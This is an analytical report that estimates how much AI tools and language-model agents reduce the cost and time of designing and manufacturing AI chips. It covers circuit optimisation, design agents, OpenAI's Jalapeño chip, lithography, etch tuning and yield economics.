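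The SK hynix example shows how a large gain in one part of a chip becomes a smaller one for the whole. The standard cells shrank by 15%, but the die also contains memory blocks, external connections and other parts that the software could not shrink as easily. Logic dies account for 14% of component costs, so a 5% smaller die would reduce the cost of making a frontier chip by about 0.7%.

### Adders and multipliers

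Because an AI chip contains so many copies of its arithmetic circuits, improving them could matter more than improving layouts. In *Inside an AI Chip*, an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, the chip designer Reiner Pope explains that multiplying a p-bit number by a q-bit number and adding the result to a running total takes p × q full adders, small circuits that each add three bits. This operation therefore takes 64 full adders for two 8-bit numbers and 16 for two 4-bit numbers.

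Nvidia was one of the first companies to apply reinforcement learning to arithmetic circuits such as adders. When an adder sums two long binary numbers, a carry from the lowest digit may affect the highest, as when adding 1 to 999. Designers speed this up with extra logic that works out many carries in parallel, but this makes the circuit larger. Nvidia's PrefixRL, from 2021, adds or removes pieces of this logic one at a time. After each change, it runs synthesis software and receives a reward based on the synthesized circuit's area and delay. Running synthesis this often is practical because an adder is tiny compared with the blocks that AlphaChip lays out.

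Nvidia reported that PrefixRL's 64-bit adder was 25% smaller than one from a leading commercial tool and just as fast. It also said that the H100's generation of chips contained nearly 13,000 circuits designed by AI. But these circuits are very small. Even if each had 10,000 transistors, together they would account for about 0.2% of the H100's 80 billion. Making them all 25% smaller would save roughly 0.05% of the die.

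AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, works on RTL code. A language model proposes changes to a program, automatic tests score them, and the model then builds on the best versions. AlphaEvolve found some unnecessary bits in a TPU circuit for matrix multiplication, and Google's engineers confirmed that the circuit still worked without them. Google published no figure for the area saved. Google also said its synthesis software had independently found the same improvement, so this example probably did not make the finished chip cheaper.

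### OpenAI's circuit figures

The most detailed recent figures come from OpenAI, which used AI to optimise circuits in Jalapeño, its custom chip for running finished models. OpenAI combined an internal AI model with XLS, a language for describing hardware, and compared the results with a human baseline, according to ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026).

| Circuit | What it does | Improvement | Quantity |
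|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 multiplier | Multiplies 16-bit numbers | 56% | PPA, not specified further |
| FP4 dot-product block | Multiplies pairs of 4-bit numbers and adds the results | 21% | PPA, not specified further |
| FP32 accumulator | Keeps a running total in 32 bits | 10% | PPA, not specified further |
| Matrix unit | Multiplies whole grids of numbers | 10% | Area |
| SIMD unit | Applies one operation to many numbers at once | 8% | Area |

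The first three percentages are hard to interpret because OpenAI has not said how it combined power, performance and area. If the 56% refers to area alone, the new multiplier is less than half the size of the old one. If it means 56% more performance per unit of area, a multiplier of the same speed is 36% smaller. If OpenAI multiplied power, delay and area and the product fell by 56%, each could have fallen by only 24%.

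The two area figures are clearer. *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026) confirms them and adds that timing and power also improved, so the smaller circuits were apparently not slower. But OpenAI did not disclose the voltage, temperature and manufacturing conditions used in the comparison. Shan and colleagues describe the baseline as the initial version of each block, which may have been a first draft that engineers would have improved without AI.

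A comparison with Nvidia suggests that OpenAI's baseline was not the best in the industry. Jalapeño's main die performs 13.4 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per second. According to Shan and colleagues, one of Nvidia's Rubin dies is similar in size, uses the same manufacturing process and performs 17.5 × 10¹⁵. OpenAI may have chosen to use less of the die for arithmetic because it designed the chip for efficiency and for running models. Still, the 10% saving does not show that AI can make Nvidia's matrix units 10% smaller.

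### What a smaller circuit is worth

A chip designer can use the area it saves to make the die smaller or to add more arithmetic. Suppose the matrix units fill 30% of a die and AI makes them 10% smaller. The die then shrinks by 3%. Logic dies make up about 14% of component costs, so the saving is

0.30 × 0.10 × 0.14 = 0.42%

On a B200, that is about $27 out of $6,400. Smaller dies also waste less of the wafer and are less likely to contain a defect. Dies that are 3% smaller would cost about 5% less each, based on the earlier formula for dies per wafer and assuming defects are spread evenly over the wafer. That raises the saving to about 0.7% of component costs, or $45. If Nvidia took the whole $45 off a $32,000 chip, the price would fall by 0.14%.

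Using the space for more matrix units is worth far more. If each unit takes up only 90% of its former area, the same part of the die holds 1 / 0.9, or 1.11, times as many units:

gain in peak operations = 1 / (1 − reduction in area)

The chip's peak speed therefore rises by 11%, or 0.15 of a doubling, about three months of progress at the current rate. This result doesn't depend on the matrix units filling 30% of the die. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) says that optimising arithmetic circuits let the company fit more computing performance into Jalapeño, so OpenAI seems to have used at least some of the saved area this way.

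| Use of the saved area | Saving in component cost per operation | Doublings of operations per dollar of component cost |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller die | 0.4–0.7% | 0.01 |
| More matrix units, same memory | 10% | 0.15 |
| More matrix units, 11% more memory | 4% | 0.06 |

The last row applies if the designer has to add memory to keep the extra units supplied with data, which removes over half of the gain. OpenAI notes that arithmetic is the main limit when a model processes a prompt, but memory speed matters more when it generates its answer one token at a time. Training is closer to processing a prompt, because the chip handles many tokens at once, so the extra units would help training more than they would help generate answers.

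The extra units also use power. In a data centre at its power limit, 11% more arithmetic per chip helps only if each operation uses less energy or the chips previously had power to spare. Shan and colleagues say OpenAI designed Jalapeño around performance per watt because power limits the company more than money or space does.

An 11% gain is close to what chip designers already achieve in a year. The forecaster who split hardware progress into its parts estimated that better use of transistors had raised operations per unit of area by about 10% a year. Some of AI's improvements will replace ones engineers would have found themselves, and those don't speed up the trend.

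AI would have a lasting effect only if it kept finding improvements that engineers would have missed. If it made matrix units another 10% smaller in every two-year generation, and memory and power kept up, the doubling time would fall from 1.7 years to about 1.5. After five generations, each unit would be 41% smaller than it would have been without AI. That may be too much to expect from rearranging adders and multipliers, which engineers have already spent decades improving. Larger gains would probably require changes to the architecture, such as simpler number formats or less movement of data.

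## AI agents that carry out chip design

AlphaChip and DSO.ai search for a better result at one stage of a design, and engineers do the other work. Several companies and research groups now use agents built on large language models to take over much of that work. They hope to get better circuits and also to make design projects shorter and less expensive, which could bring better chips to market sooner and let more companies afford to design them.

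### How an agent works through a design

An agent is a language model that can run commands on a computer, read the output and decide what to do next. Chip design suits agents because engineers control most of their design software with written scripts and get written reports back.

The startup Verkor built one of the first agents to take a processor from written requirements to a finished layout. Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026), in *Design Conductor*, describe how it worked:

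1. The agent turned the requirements into a detailed plan and checked it by tracing instructions through the processor one clock cycle at a time.
2. It wrote RTL for each part, along with a test, and corrected the part until it passed.
3. It joined the parts, ran whole programs on the simulated processor and compared the results with those of Spike, a standard simulator for this type of processor.
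4. It ran the synthesis and layout software, read the timing report and rewrote the RTL where signals arrived too late.

At the third step, the simulated processor once stored a wrong value. The agent wrote a short program to search the recorded signals and found the cause. After a jump to another part of the code it was running, the processor still executed an instruction it should have discarded.

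The fourth step is often the hardest. A signal has to travel from one storage element to the next within a single clock cycle, and the timing report gives the time left over:

slack = clock period − delay of the slowest path

If the slack is negative, the chip will make errors at that clock speed. Suppose the target period is 640 picoseconds and the slack is −6.65 picoseconds. The shortest period that works is then 646.65 picoseconds, or 1.55 GHz. Engineers call removing all negative slack "timing closure". The timing report identifies the slow path, but the agent still has to work out whether to change the RTL, the layout or the software settings.

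### Processors from a page of requirements

Verkor used a 219-word document to ask Design Conductor for a simple processor that uses RISC-V, an open instruction set. The agent finished a layout in twelve hours without further help. Its clock speed was 1.48 GHz, a little below the 1.6 GHz requested. No factory can make this layout as it stands, because the agent used ASAP7, an academic imitation of a 7-nanometre process. The processor also covers only 0.0028 mm² without its caches, so about 285,000 copies would fit on one of the B200's logic dies.

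Krishna and colleagues report that the agent sometimes treated RTL like ordinary software. It assumed that fewer dependent lines of code would mean a faster circuit, although RTL describes circuits that all operate at once. The agent also needed very exact requirements. When the document set no limit on the average number of clock cycles per instruction, it sometimes designed a much slower processor.

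Soon afterward, Hsu, an independent researcher, used publicly available Claude models to design a slightly simpler RISC-V processor, as described in *From Natural Language to a 1.55GHz Verified GDS on ASAP7*. Four runs took 2 hours and 34 minutes in total and cost $9.80 in tokens.

These processors are close to textbook exercises, and the models' training data may have included open-source versions. Training data is a less likely explanation for the design produced by Verkor's next system. Krishna, Krishna and Chin report in *Design Conductor 2.0* (2026) that the system spent 80 hours designing an accelerator for TurboQuant, a method for compressing the data a language model keeps in memory while it generates text. Google had announced TurboQuant only weeks earlier, and the researchers knew of no existing hardware for it. The design has 5,129 arithmetic units and would cover an estimated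 5.7 mm² in a 16-nanometre process, under 1% of the area of a B200 die.

The agent tested this accelerator on all 36 layers of a small language model, but with only 64 tokens of context, because Verkor had too few servers to simulate more. The agent used the most tokens on checking the design and getting it to meet its timing requirements. The main bottleneck was human review time.

### Where agents fail

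Current models usually write small pieces of RTL correctly. *BEHAVE* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Terra passed 95.7–99.4% of the tasks in three established tests on the first attempt, and 85.0% in a harder one. But Zang and colleagues warn that high scores on these small tasks can be a misleading measure of a model's ability to design a real chip.

Agents do much worse when the circuit also has to be fast enough after layout. *TicTacBench* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 slow circuits to speed up. The agents could run a limited number of pre-layout timing checks, but couldn't run the full layout. The best agent, which used GPT-5.4, closed timing on 16 of the 30. Its circuits were also 7% worse on average in area multiplied by delay, so it often used extra silicon to gain speed. Many designs that met their timing target before layout missed it afterwards.

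*OpenLayout* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could write correct commands for commercial layout software. On one of the two layout tools, Gemini 3.1 Pro got 19% right at the first attempt. It got 60% right when it could consult manuals and guidebooks, and 80% when it worked within a team of agents that had notes from experienced engineers on each stage. Most of the initial failures therefore seem to come from missing knowledge, which the software vendors are well placed to supply.

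With the engineers' notes, the agents then laid out ten complete designs for TSMC's 28-nanometre process. Six met their timing targets and broke none of the foundry's layout rules. One small design missed its timing target. The other three were the largest, with 270,000 to 1.5 million cells, and still had 19 to 125 rule violations. Engineers normally have to fix such violations before manufacture. *AgentDRC* (2026) describes agents built for this job, which fixed up to 30% of difficult violations at the first attempt and 56% within five.

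An agent can know how to do each step and still fail to complete the whole process. Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Agents Really Complete RTL-to-GDS?*, asked agents to take a small processor from RTL to a finished layout with commercial software, comparing four models and three ways of organising the agents. Written instructions improved the agents' grasp of individual steps but did not make them reliable over the whole process. Commands that work only in a certain version or mode of the software were a major cause of failure. Agents that got equally far could differ 141-fold in cost efficiency, which relates design quality to the time and money spent.

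Some of these tests used models that were well behind the best ones by late 2026, so current agents probably fail less often. The difficulty with large designs matters more for AI chips, which are far larger than any design in these tests.

### Redwood and commercial tools

The startup Architect Labs attempted to design a complete AI accelerator, called Redwood. Two people wrote the specification, and an AI system produced the rest in under two weeks, including the RTL, tests, formal proofs and software, according to *Redwood* (2026). The design runs language models on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture.

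That is good evidence that the logic works, but weak evidence about speed and power. Buntz (2026), in *Startup Architect Labs says its AI-designed chip beats NVIDIA’s Jetson Orin Nano*, reports that the FPGA version runs at 250 MHz. Architect Labs projects that a version made in Samsung's 8-nanometre process would run models 1.75 times as fast as Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano and use 47% less power. The Jetson is a small computer for devices such as robots, so even if the projection is right, Redwood could not compete with a data centre chip.

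Architect Labs has raised $24 million to compete with Broadcom and Marvell in custom chip design (Reuters, *Architect Labs raises $24 million to take on Broadcom, Marvell custom chip*, 2026). Ricursive Intelligence wants to automate the whole design process, from architecture to layout. Its investor Sequoia Capital, in *Partnering with Ricursive Intelligence*, imagines chip design taking days instead of two to three years, but this has not yet been achieved.

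The AI tools that chip companies already use, such as DSO.ai and Cerebrus, are narrower than agents and mostly tune software settings. Language-model agents can also tune these settings. Ghose, Kahng and Pramanik (2026) describe one that matched the results of a standard search method in about 40% fewer attempts. They also discuss agents that rewrite the design software itself, which could help engineers who never use an agent directly.

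### OpenAI's Jalapeño

Jalapeño is much closer to a commercial AI chip than Redwood is. OpenAI designed its core and Broadcom contributed specialist knowledge, according to Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026). Broadcom's work included turning the design into silicon that could be manufactured and supplying the networking technology, while the manufacturer Celestica worked on the boards and racks (OpenAI, 2026). Each chip has one large compute die, made with TSMC's 3-nanometre process, and uses HBM4 memory. A rack holds 128 chips, and the network can connect 16 racks.

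OpenAI measured how quickly Jalapeño runs three freely available models, using a benchmark from SemiAnalysis.

| Model | Nvidia chip | Throughput per kilowatt | Throughput per chip | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | GB200 | 1.9× | 1.1× | 1.0 s (Nvidia 1.8 s) |
| DeepSeek R1 | GB300 | 1.7× | 0.8× | 1.7 s (Nvidia 6.0 s) |
| Kimi K2.5 | GB300 | 1.5× | 0.8× | 1.6 s (Nvidia 5.3 s) |

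*Peak throughput relative to the Nvidia chip. The per-chip figures multiply OpenAI's results per kilowatt by each chip's rated power.*

Jalapeño's throughput advantage comes from using less power. A GB300 produces more text than a Jalapeño chip on the two larger models, but has twice the rated power. Jalapeño is therefore clearly better for a company short of electricity. If the constraint is money, a Jalapeño chip has to cost at least 20% less than a GB300 to be better value on those models, before counting power. That should be easy if OpenAI pays Broadcom's margin instead of Nvidia's.

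Shan and colleagues confirmed the benchmark runs in OpenAI's lab, but they note that the test uses single questions and answers, which are easier to optimise for than long agent tasks. They also think Nvidia's newer Rubin is the fairer comparison. Jalapeño produces more text per megawatt than Rubin and about the same amount per dollar. However, the Rubin results used speculative decoding, which Jalapeño did not yet use. In this technique, a small model drafts text for the large one to check, which can cut costs three- to fivefold.

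None of these results apply to training. Jalapeño is an inference chip, and Axios notes that OpenAI still depends heavily on Nvidia and others to train new models.

### How much of the nine months was due to AI

OpenAI says Jalapeño went from initial design to tape-out in nine months, and believes this is a record for an advanced chip of its kind. Krishna and colleagues say a leading-edge chip usually takes 18 to 36 months.

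Shan and colleagues count about 16 months, from mid-2024, when they say hiring and design work began, to tape-out in November 2025. OpenAI's nine months would begin around February 2025, so its count probably leaves out some of the early work. Sixteen months is the fairer figure to compare with the usual range, and it is only two months below the lower end.

AI was one of several reasons for the speed. OpenAI says its models helped engineers try out different implementations, shortened the cycle of designing, measuring and checking, and improved the arithmetic circuits. But it also credits Broadcom's expertise and close cooperation between its own hardware and software engineers. A team that can use Broadcom's existing networking technology has less to design from scratch. Shan and colleagues add that OpenAI spent a lot of money, made pragmatic choices and had a very strong team with no older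 products to stay compatible with.

OpenAI has not published an estimate of how many months AI saved on Jalapeño. The models available before November 2025 were much weaker than today's, and Krishna and colleagues describe their December 2025 agent as a skilled implementer rather than a true designer, so AI probably accounts for only a minority of the time saved. It could account for much more of the time saved on OpenAI's second and third chips, which are already in development.

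The evidence that AI sped up the programming of the finished chip is stronger. OpenAI used its coding agent to get three models running well on the chip within two months, although it had not originally planned for them. For selected parts of GPT-OSS, AI-written programs ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as those written by human experts. AI programming could also lower the software barrier for other rivals of Nvidia.

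### What a shorter project is worth

If every new chip arrived earlier, buyers would always be further along the same trend:

gain in FLOP per dollar = 2^(years saved / doubling time)

At a doubling time of 1.7 years, saving twelve months gives an improvement of 2^(1/1.7), or about 1.5 times. The gain happens only once, because buyers would stay a year ahead without their lead growing.

Saving twelve months would also gain at most a factor of 1.5, because that figure assumes that everything in the chip improves a year sooner. A faster design team can't use a manufacturing process or a type of memory that doesn't exist yet. Despite its short schedule, Jalapeño uses the same generation of process and memory as Rubin, which taped out a month earlier. If a shorter project brings forward only the better use of transistors, which adds about 10% a year by the earlier estimate, saving a year gains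 a factor of about 1.1.

| Time saved | Everything arrives earlier | Only design improvements arrive earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.23× | 1.05× |
| 12 months | 1.50× | 1.10× |
| 24 months | 2.26× | 1.21× |

*One-off gain in FLOP per dollar.*

Shorter projects could change the rate if companies also released new chips more often. Suppose a company releases a new generation every 18 months instead of every 24, and each still contains two years' worth of design improvements. If manufacturing and memory improve at their usual pace, the doubling time falls from 1.7 years to about 1.6. But companies already work on several generations at once, so shorter projects don't necessarily lead to more frequent releases.

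Shorter design projects might help more by making specialised chips less risky. A company that needs three years to design a chip has to guess what AI models will look like when the chip is ready. Verkor published its TurboQuant accelerator about six weeks after Google announced the method. If designers could work that quickly on large chips, they could build circuits for models already in use, although those models could still change during manufacturing.

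### Cheaper design and new entrants

Krishna and colleagues put the cost of bringing a leading-edge chip to market at well over $400 million, with verification often accounting for more than half. A set of masks for TSMC's 2-nanometre process costs over $30 million, which agents can't reduce. If agents cut all the other costs by 90%, the total would fall from $400 million to about $67 million.

If a company saves $19,200 per chip by replacing Nvidia's chips with its own, as in the earlier calculation, it would recover $400 million after about 21,000 chips and $67 million after about 3,500. Google and Amazon need far more chips than that, so cheaper design matters mainly for smaller cloud companies and AI developers. At the smallest scale, *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes one person who directed a group of agents and taped out a small chip in five weeks, on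 a manufacturing run shared with other designers.

More entrants would lower the price of training compute only slightly. In the simple model of competition, going from two equal sellers to four lowers the price by about as much as two months of progress, and only if there is spare manufacturing capacity.

Agents might save more by competing with Broadcom. In the earlier example, a design partner's 50% margin brought the price of a custom chip to $12,800. Cutting that margin to 25% would lower the price to about $8,500, a one-off saving of a third. But Broadcom also supplies networking technology and production experience, which an agent would not replace.

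### What happens after tape-out

Most of the time between the start of a chip project and the chip's large-scale use comes after the design is finished, when agents can do much less.

| Stage of Jalapeño | Duration | End |
|---|---|---|
| Design, by OpenAI's count | 9 months | November 2025 |
| Making and packaging the first chips | About 6 months | About May 2026 |
| Testing in the lab before the first results | 3 months | August 2026 |
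| Further testing and preparation for use | About 4 months | End of 2026 (planned) |
| Increasing production | 12 months | End of 2027 (planned) |

*Based on dates from OpenAI and from Shan and colleagues.*

The stages after tape-out add up to about 25 months, so even if agents had designed Jalapeño in a day, the project would have been only about a quarter shorter than its 34 months. Nvidia moves faster after tape-out because it has more experience, but Rubin still took about ten months to start reaching customers.

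AI can shorten some of this work, especially writing software and analysing test results, but it can't make a wafer pass through a factory much faster. Turning a finished wafer into chips ready for sale then takes about another ten weeks.

An agent's mistakes can cancel the time it saves in design. If engineers find a serious fault in the first chips, the foundry may need new masks and must make the chips again, which would take about another six months at Jalapeño's pace. Sequoia Capital cites reports from 2024 that a delay of several months to Blackwell could cost more than $10 billion in revenue.

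## AI in chip fabrication

After tape-out, a chip's cost depends on how many working dies and packages manufacturers get from their wafers and machines. Manufacturers use AI in several parts of this work, including etching, which removes material from the wafer, and deposition, which adds it.

| Job | What goes in | What the software chooses or predicts | What engineers measure |
|---|---|---|---|
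| Computing masks | The circuit pattern and models of the optics and chemistry | The shapes to draw on the mask | How far printed edges are from their intended positions |
| Tuning etching and deposition | Machine settings and results from earlier tests | The next settings to try | The shape of the hole or film, and the cost of the tests |
| Detecting defects | Microscope images of wafers and packages | Which marks are defects, and of what type | Missed defects, false alarms and eventually yield |
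| Scheduling machines | The position of every batch of wafers and the state of every machine | Which batch each machine processes next | Wafers per day and time spent in the factory |
| Simulating devices and materials | Arrangements of atoms, transistor shapes or gas flows | How the material, transistor or machine will behave | Agreement with experiments, and computing time |

Graphics processors also speed up many of these jobs without AI, by running ordinary physics calculations faster. Nvidia sells processors for both purposes and often announces the results together, so a large speed-up in a chip factory isn't necessarily evidence about AI.

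### Computing the mask patterns

The features on a mask are so fine that light spreads as it passes through them and blurs the printed image. If engineers simply copied the circuit onto the mask, corners would come out rounded and lines too short. They therefore work backwards, looking for a distorted mask that prints the right pattern. In simplified form, the software chooses the mask M that minimises

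error = Σ (print(M) − target)²

Here print(M) simulates the optics and the chemistry on the wafer, and the sum covers every point of the pattern. Full physical models of the chemistry are slow or hard to build. For etching, manufacturers widely use simpler models fitted to measurements, sometimes with neural networks, according to *Advancements and challenges in inverse lithography technology*.

Calculating the masks for one chip can take 30 million processor-hours or more, according to eeNews Europe's *tmsc taps synopsys for 2nm computational lithography*. Nvidia's cuLitho software moves the calculation from ordinary processors to graphics processors. In tests, it ran 45 times as fast for masks with curved shapes and nearly 60 times as fast for masks with only horizontal and vertical edges.

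Those gains come from accelerated computing. At the start of the calculation, a generative AI model proposes a nearly correct mask, and conventional physics methods then work out the final one. NVIDIA reports that this doubles the speed again. A mistake by the AI model should do little more than add computing time, because the physics methods can correct it.

The gains in production are much smaller than in tests. NVIDIA (2026) says TSMC gets a 20–50% improvement in cost-effectiveness or completion time compared with ordinary processors, at the same cost of ownership. The test figures probably ignored how much more graphics processors cost. In 2025, NVIDIA also announced a 20-fold performance improvement in Samsung's mask software, but that figure doesn't account for cost either.

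Cheaper mask calculations barely affect the price of a chip. At 10 cents per processor-hour, about the cloud price used in the earlier AlphaChip estimate, 30 million processor-hours cost $3 million, or 60 cents per chip when spread over 5 million Blackwell chips.

The research institute imec used cuLitho for a compute-intensive mask correction method and improved the process window by 30%, according to NVIDIA. The process window is the range of focus and exposure errors within which a pattern still prints correctly. A wider window should mean fewer faulty chips, but how many fewer depends on how much of the loss comes from printing errors.

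### Engineers and algorithms on the same etching problem

The best-designed test of AI in process tuning was a game. Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues at Lam Research, which makes etching machines, gave engineers and algorithms the same simulated etching problem to solve (*Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development*, 2023).

The task was to etch a deep, narrow hole in a film of silicon dioxide. Players chose values for 11 settings, such as gas flows, pressure and power. A simulator calibrated on real data then returned six measurements and a picture of the hole. Each combination of settings, or recipe, cost $1,000 to test, and each batch of recipes cost another $1,000, roughly as in a real laboratory. The player who met all the targets for the least money won. A random recipe had a 0.003% chance of success.

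Six process engineers with PhDs played, three senior (more than seven years' experience) and three junior (less than one year). The senior engineers spent about half as much as the junior ones for the same progress. The best senior engineer needed $105,000.

The algorithms were three versions of Bayesian optimisation, a standard method for problems in which each test is expensive. After each test, the program updates a statistical model that predicts how untested recipes will do and how uncertain each prediction is. The most successful version chose its next recipe with a rule of this kind:

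next recipe = the one with the lowest (predicted distance from target − κ × uncertainty)

A larger κ makes the program explore more. With κ at 1, the program would choose a recipe with a predicted distance of 12 and an uncertainty of 4 over one with a distance of 10 and an uncertainty of 1, because 12 − 4 = 8 is lower than 10 − 1 = 9.

The algorithms started with no knowledge of etching and 32 random recipes. Each ran 100 times.

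| Player | Result |
|---|---|
| Best engineer | $105,000 |
| Three algorithms alone | 13 of 300 runs cost less than $105,000 |
| One algorithm's run, continued until it met the target | $739,000 |
| Best engineer, then best algorithm | $52,000 (median of 100 runs) |

In the mixed strategy, the best engineer started, then gave the algorithms the results so far and a narrower range for each setting. Even a random recipe within that range was 90 times as likely to succeed. This means much of the engineer's contribution was ruling out bad regions. Near the target, the algorithms did better. The engineers struggled to meet all the requirements at once and changed only one or two settings in 95% of their recipes, while the algorithms could change many together.

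The timing of the handover from engineer to algorithm also mattered. Kanarik and colleagues tried five handover points. At the earliest, all three algorithms failed to beat the engineer's cost in most runs. The third point was best, and after it the engineer's extra tests added cost without helping the algorithm much.

The halved cost probably overstates the savings a little. It comes from the best of 15 combinations of algorithm and handover point, and a factory would have to choose one in advance. The engineer also played only once, so luck could have affected the $105,000. But the rules also handicapped the algorithms, which tested one recipe per batch at $2,000 per recipe, while the engineers averaged four per batch at $1,250 per recipe.

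Kanarik and colleagues expected that algorithms with some built-in process knowledge could take over from engineers earlier. Developers now train language models on much of the published chemistry, so the 2023 result probably overstates how much of the early work needs an engineer. It is still good evidence that a program with neither process knowledge nor cheap data wastes a lot of money.

Engineers may also distrust recipes that nobody can explain. *Interpretable self-driving sputtering epitaxy reveals human-usable growth rules for β-Ga2O3 films* describes one way to address this. Researchers used Bayesian optimisation to tune the four settings of a real laboratory machine that deposits films of gallium oxide, a semiconductor, and extracted simple rules from the results. A person who followed the rules, adjusting one setting at a time, nearly matched the algorithm's best film in 58 runs.

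The saving on test wafers alone is small. If a chip process had 250 plasma steps and each saved $53,000, the total would be about $13 million, compared with the roughly $8 billion TSMC spent on research and development in 2025, based on its annual report. Getting a new process into production a few months sooner would be worth far more than the saving on wafers.

### Simulating materials and machines

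Simulation lets engineers skip some wafer tests. TSMC simulates the chemistry of candidate materials with cuEST, an Nvidia library that, like most of cuLitho, runs physics calculations on faster hardware. Nvidia reports an average speed-up of 50 times.

Engineers can train a neural network on the results of a physics simulation, then use the network in place of the simulation. According to NVIDIA, this helped cut the time for some plasma predictions from days to as little as milliseconds in a demonstration for Lam Research. Such networks are approximate. *EPreNet*, a paper on predicting the shape of etched features, mentions one that predicted etching bias, the gap between the intended and etched edges, with an average error just under 15%. That may be accurate enough to rule out poor settings, but engineers still have to test the final settings on real wafers.

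Some of the announced gains are forecasts. NVIDIA lists a 30-fold speed-up at Lam among its headline results, but Lam has not yet added the software to its simulator and expects at most a 30-fold speed-up for some etching models.

If engineers spend a tenth of their time waiting for simulations, making the simulations 50 times as fast would shorten development by just under a tenth, unless the engineers can also replace wafer tests with simulations.

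### Defects, control and scheduling in working factories

Manufacturers inspect wafers between steps and take close-up images of suspicious marks. An image classifier separates harmless marks from defects and sorts the defects by type. Engineers then use the type and location to find the faulty machine or step before it ruins more wafers.

NVIDIA reports that TSMC has used AI to get better at detecting nanometre-scale defects. Micron has a live system that finds both known and new defect patterns. *Chipmakers turn to AI to speed design, verification and defect detection* (Kumar, 2026) quotes a Micron director who sees "a huge difference" from the company's older system. Neither NVIDIA nor the director gives a figure for the improvement.

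Companies that give figures mostly report computing speed. KLA, which makes inspection machines, found that a new Nvidia image-processing program ran 50 times as fast as earlier versions on ordinary processors. But KLA's own hand-tuned program was already about as fast, so factories may notice no difference.

Manufacturers are also buying better inspection equipment. 권 (2026) reports in *삼성·SK, 반도체 수율 확보 총력…'분석실' 대거 업그레이드* that Samsung and SK hynix are upgrading their defect-analysis laboratories. Applied Materials (2026) has introduced electron-beam machines that inspect advanced packages, along with equipment meant to raise the yield of stacked chips. These purchases may well improve yields, but they are not evidence about AI.

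Between inspections, control software adjusts machines to correct for drift. TSMC condenses hundreds of thousands of process parameters from thousands of steps into inputs for its machine-learning models, and Nvidia reports a significant reduction in variation. TSMC also runs its scheduling software on Nvidia's chips, which lets the software handle more complicated constraints.

The most useful field result covers TSMC's factories as a whole. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told analysts in January that AI had improved productivity there by "1% or 2%" (TSMC, 2026). The figure is rough, and Wei did not split it between scheduling and other uses. He said the improvement was free to TSMC and helped its gross margin, so customers apparently did not get lower prices. If every manufacturer of logic, memory and packaging made 2% more at the same total cost and passed on the saving, chip buyers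 would gain the equivalent of about two and a half weeks of progress at the current rate.

Yields also rise without AI, so AI's contribution is hard to measure. Wei said the defect density at TSMC's Arizona factory was almost equal to that in Taiwan, about a year after the factory began high-volume production. Practice and experienced engineers could explain much of that.

### What better yield is worth

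Better packaging yield is worth more than better die yield, because each failed package takes its dies and memory with it.

| Improvement | Saving per B200 | Share of the $6,400 production cost |
|---|---|---|
| Die yield from 60% to 80% | $220 | 3% |
| Packaging yield from 80% to 95% | $740 | 12% |
| Both | $970 | 15% |

*Based on Epoch AI's costs. The first row leaves out the effect on failed packages, which would bring the saving to about $270.*

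Raising die yield from 60% to 80% cuts the cost of each die by a quarter, but the pair costs only about $870 before the improvement. Raising packaging yield from 80% to 95% cuts the cost of dies and memory per working chip from $4,690 ($3,750 / 0.80) to $3,950 ($3,750 / 0.95). If TSMC also passed on its packaging savings, the buyer would save about $170 more.

If Nvidia cut the price of a $32,000 chip by the full $970, the price would fall by 3%. If it instead kept an 80% margin, the price would fall by 15%. In that case, with chips making up half the cost of the system, a dollar would buy about 8% more compute, equivalent to just over two months of progress.

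During a shortage, the extra chips may matter more than the lower cost. Raising packaging yield from 80% to 95% produces 19% more chips from the same dies and memory. In the earlier model of competition, 19% more chips would lower the price by about 12%, even if Nvidia did not intend to pass on its savings. Better die yield would help less while memory is scarce, because there would be no memory for the additional dies.

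Memory makers have their own yield problem. A stack of 12 layers works only if every layer and every joint works, so in the simplest case

stack yield = (yield per layer)¹²

Raising the share of memory layers that work from 99% to 99.5% would raise the share of working stacks from 89% to 94% and lower the maker's cost per working stack by about 6%. But SK hynix sells memory for far more than it costs to make, so buyers would benefit mainly from the extra supply.

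Manufacturers that are behind have the most to gain from AI. Samsung's yield on its 2-nanometre process is reportedly near 55%, too low to make a profit, according to Tom's Hardware's *Samsung's fab roadmaps examined*. At 80%, Samsung would get 45% more working chips from each wafer. If AI helped Samsung catch up, the foundry market would become more competitive. But AI could just as easily widen TSMC's lead, because TSMC has far more production data. TSMC says it made 12,682 different products for 534 customers in 2025.

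### Why yield gains run out

If defects are scattered at random over a wafer, the yield is

yield = e^(−die area × defects per unit of area)

For a die of 8 cm², a 60% yield means about 0.064 fatal defects per cm². To reach 80%, the factory has to eliminate 56% of them. Each halving of defects helps less than the one before. Starting from 60%, the first halving raises yield to 77%, the second to 88% and the third to 94%, which adds 29%, 14% and 7% to the number of working dies. After that, little remains to gain, since yield can't exceed 100%.

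Each new process or package brings new defects, so AI could help again each time. TSMC spent part of 2025 raising the yield of its 2-nanometre process and had already begun learning how to do the same for a later one. It also expected customers to begin volume production of larger CoWoS-L packages in 2026, which could lower packaging yields again.

Even so, the rate of progress might not change. Suppose yield normally rises steadily from 60% to 80% over the first two years of a process, and AI cuts that to one year. Average yield over the two years rises from 70% to 75%, so the factory makes 7% more working dies. If AI does the same in every later generation, output stays 7% higher but grows no faster than before.

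Data is scarcest when a process is new. Engineers typically test about a hundred of the trillions of possible recipes for a step. Semiconductor Engineering's *balancing ai and engineering expertise in the fab* explains that models with so little data tend to memorise the tests instead of learning a general pattern. Companies also keep their data secret. The Micron director told Kumar that about 80% of the data behind its models is internal, so an outside AI developer would struggle to train a good general model of chip manufacturing.

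Engineers can measure an etched hole soon after making it, but may not know how a change to the process affects working chips until the wafers have gone through the remaining steps, which can take weeks or months. If a full test takes three months, engineers can run only four in sequence each year, however quickly AI analyses the results. Running several tests at once uses more wafers and machine time.

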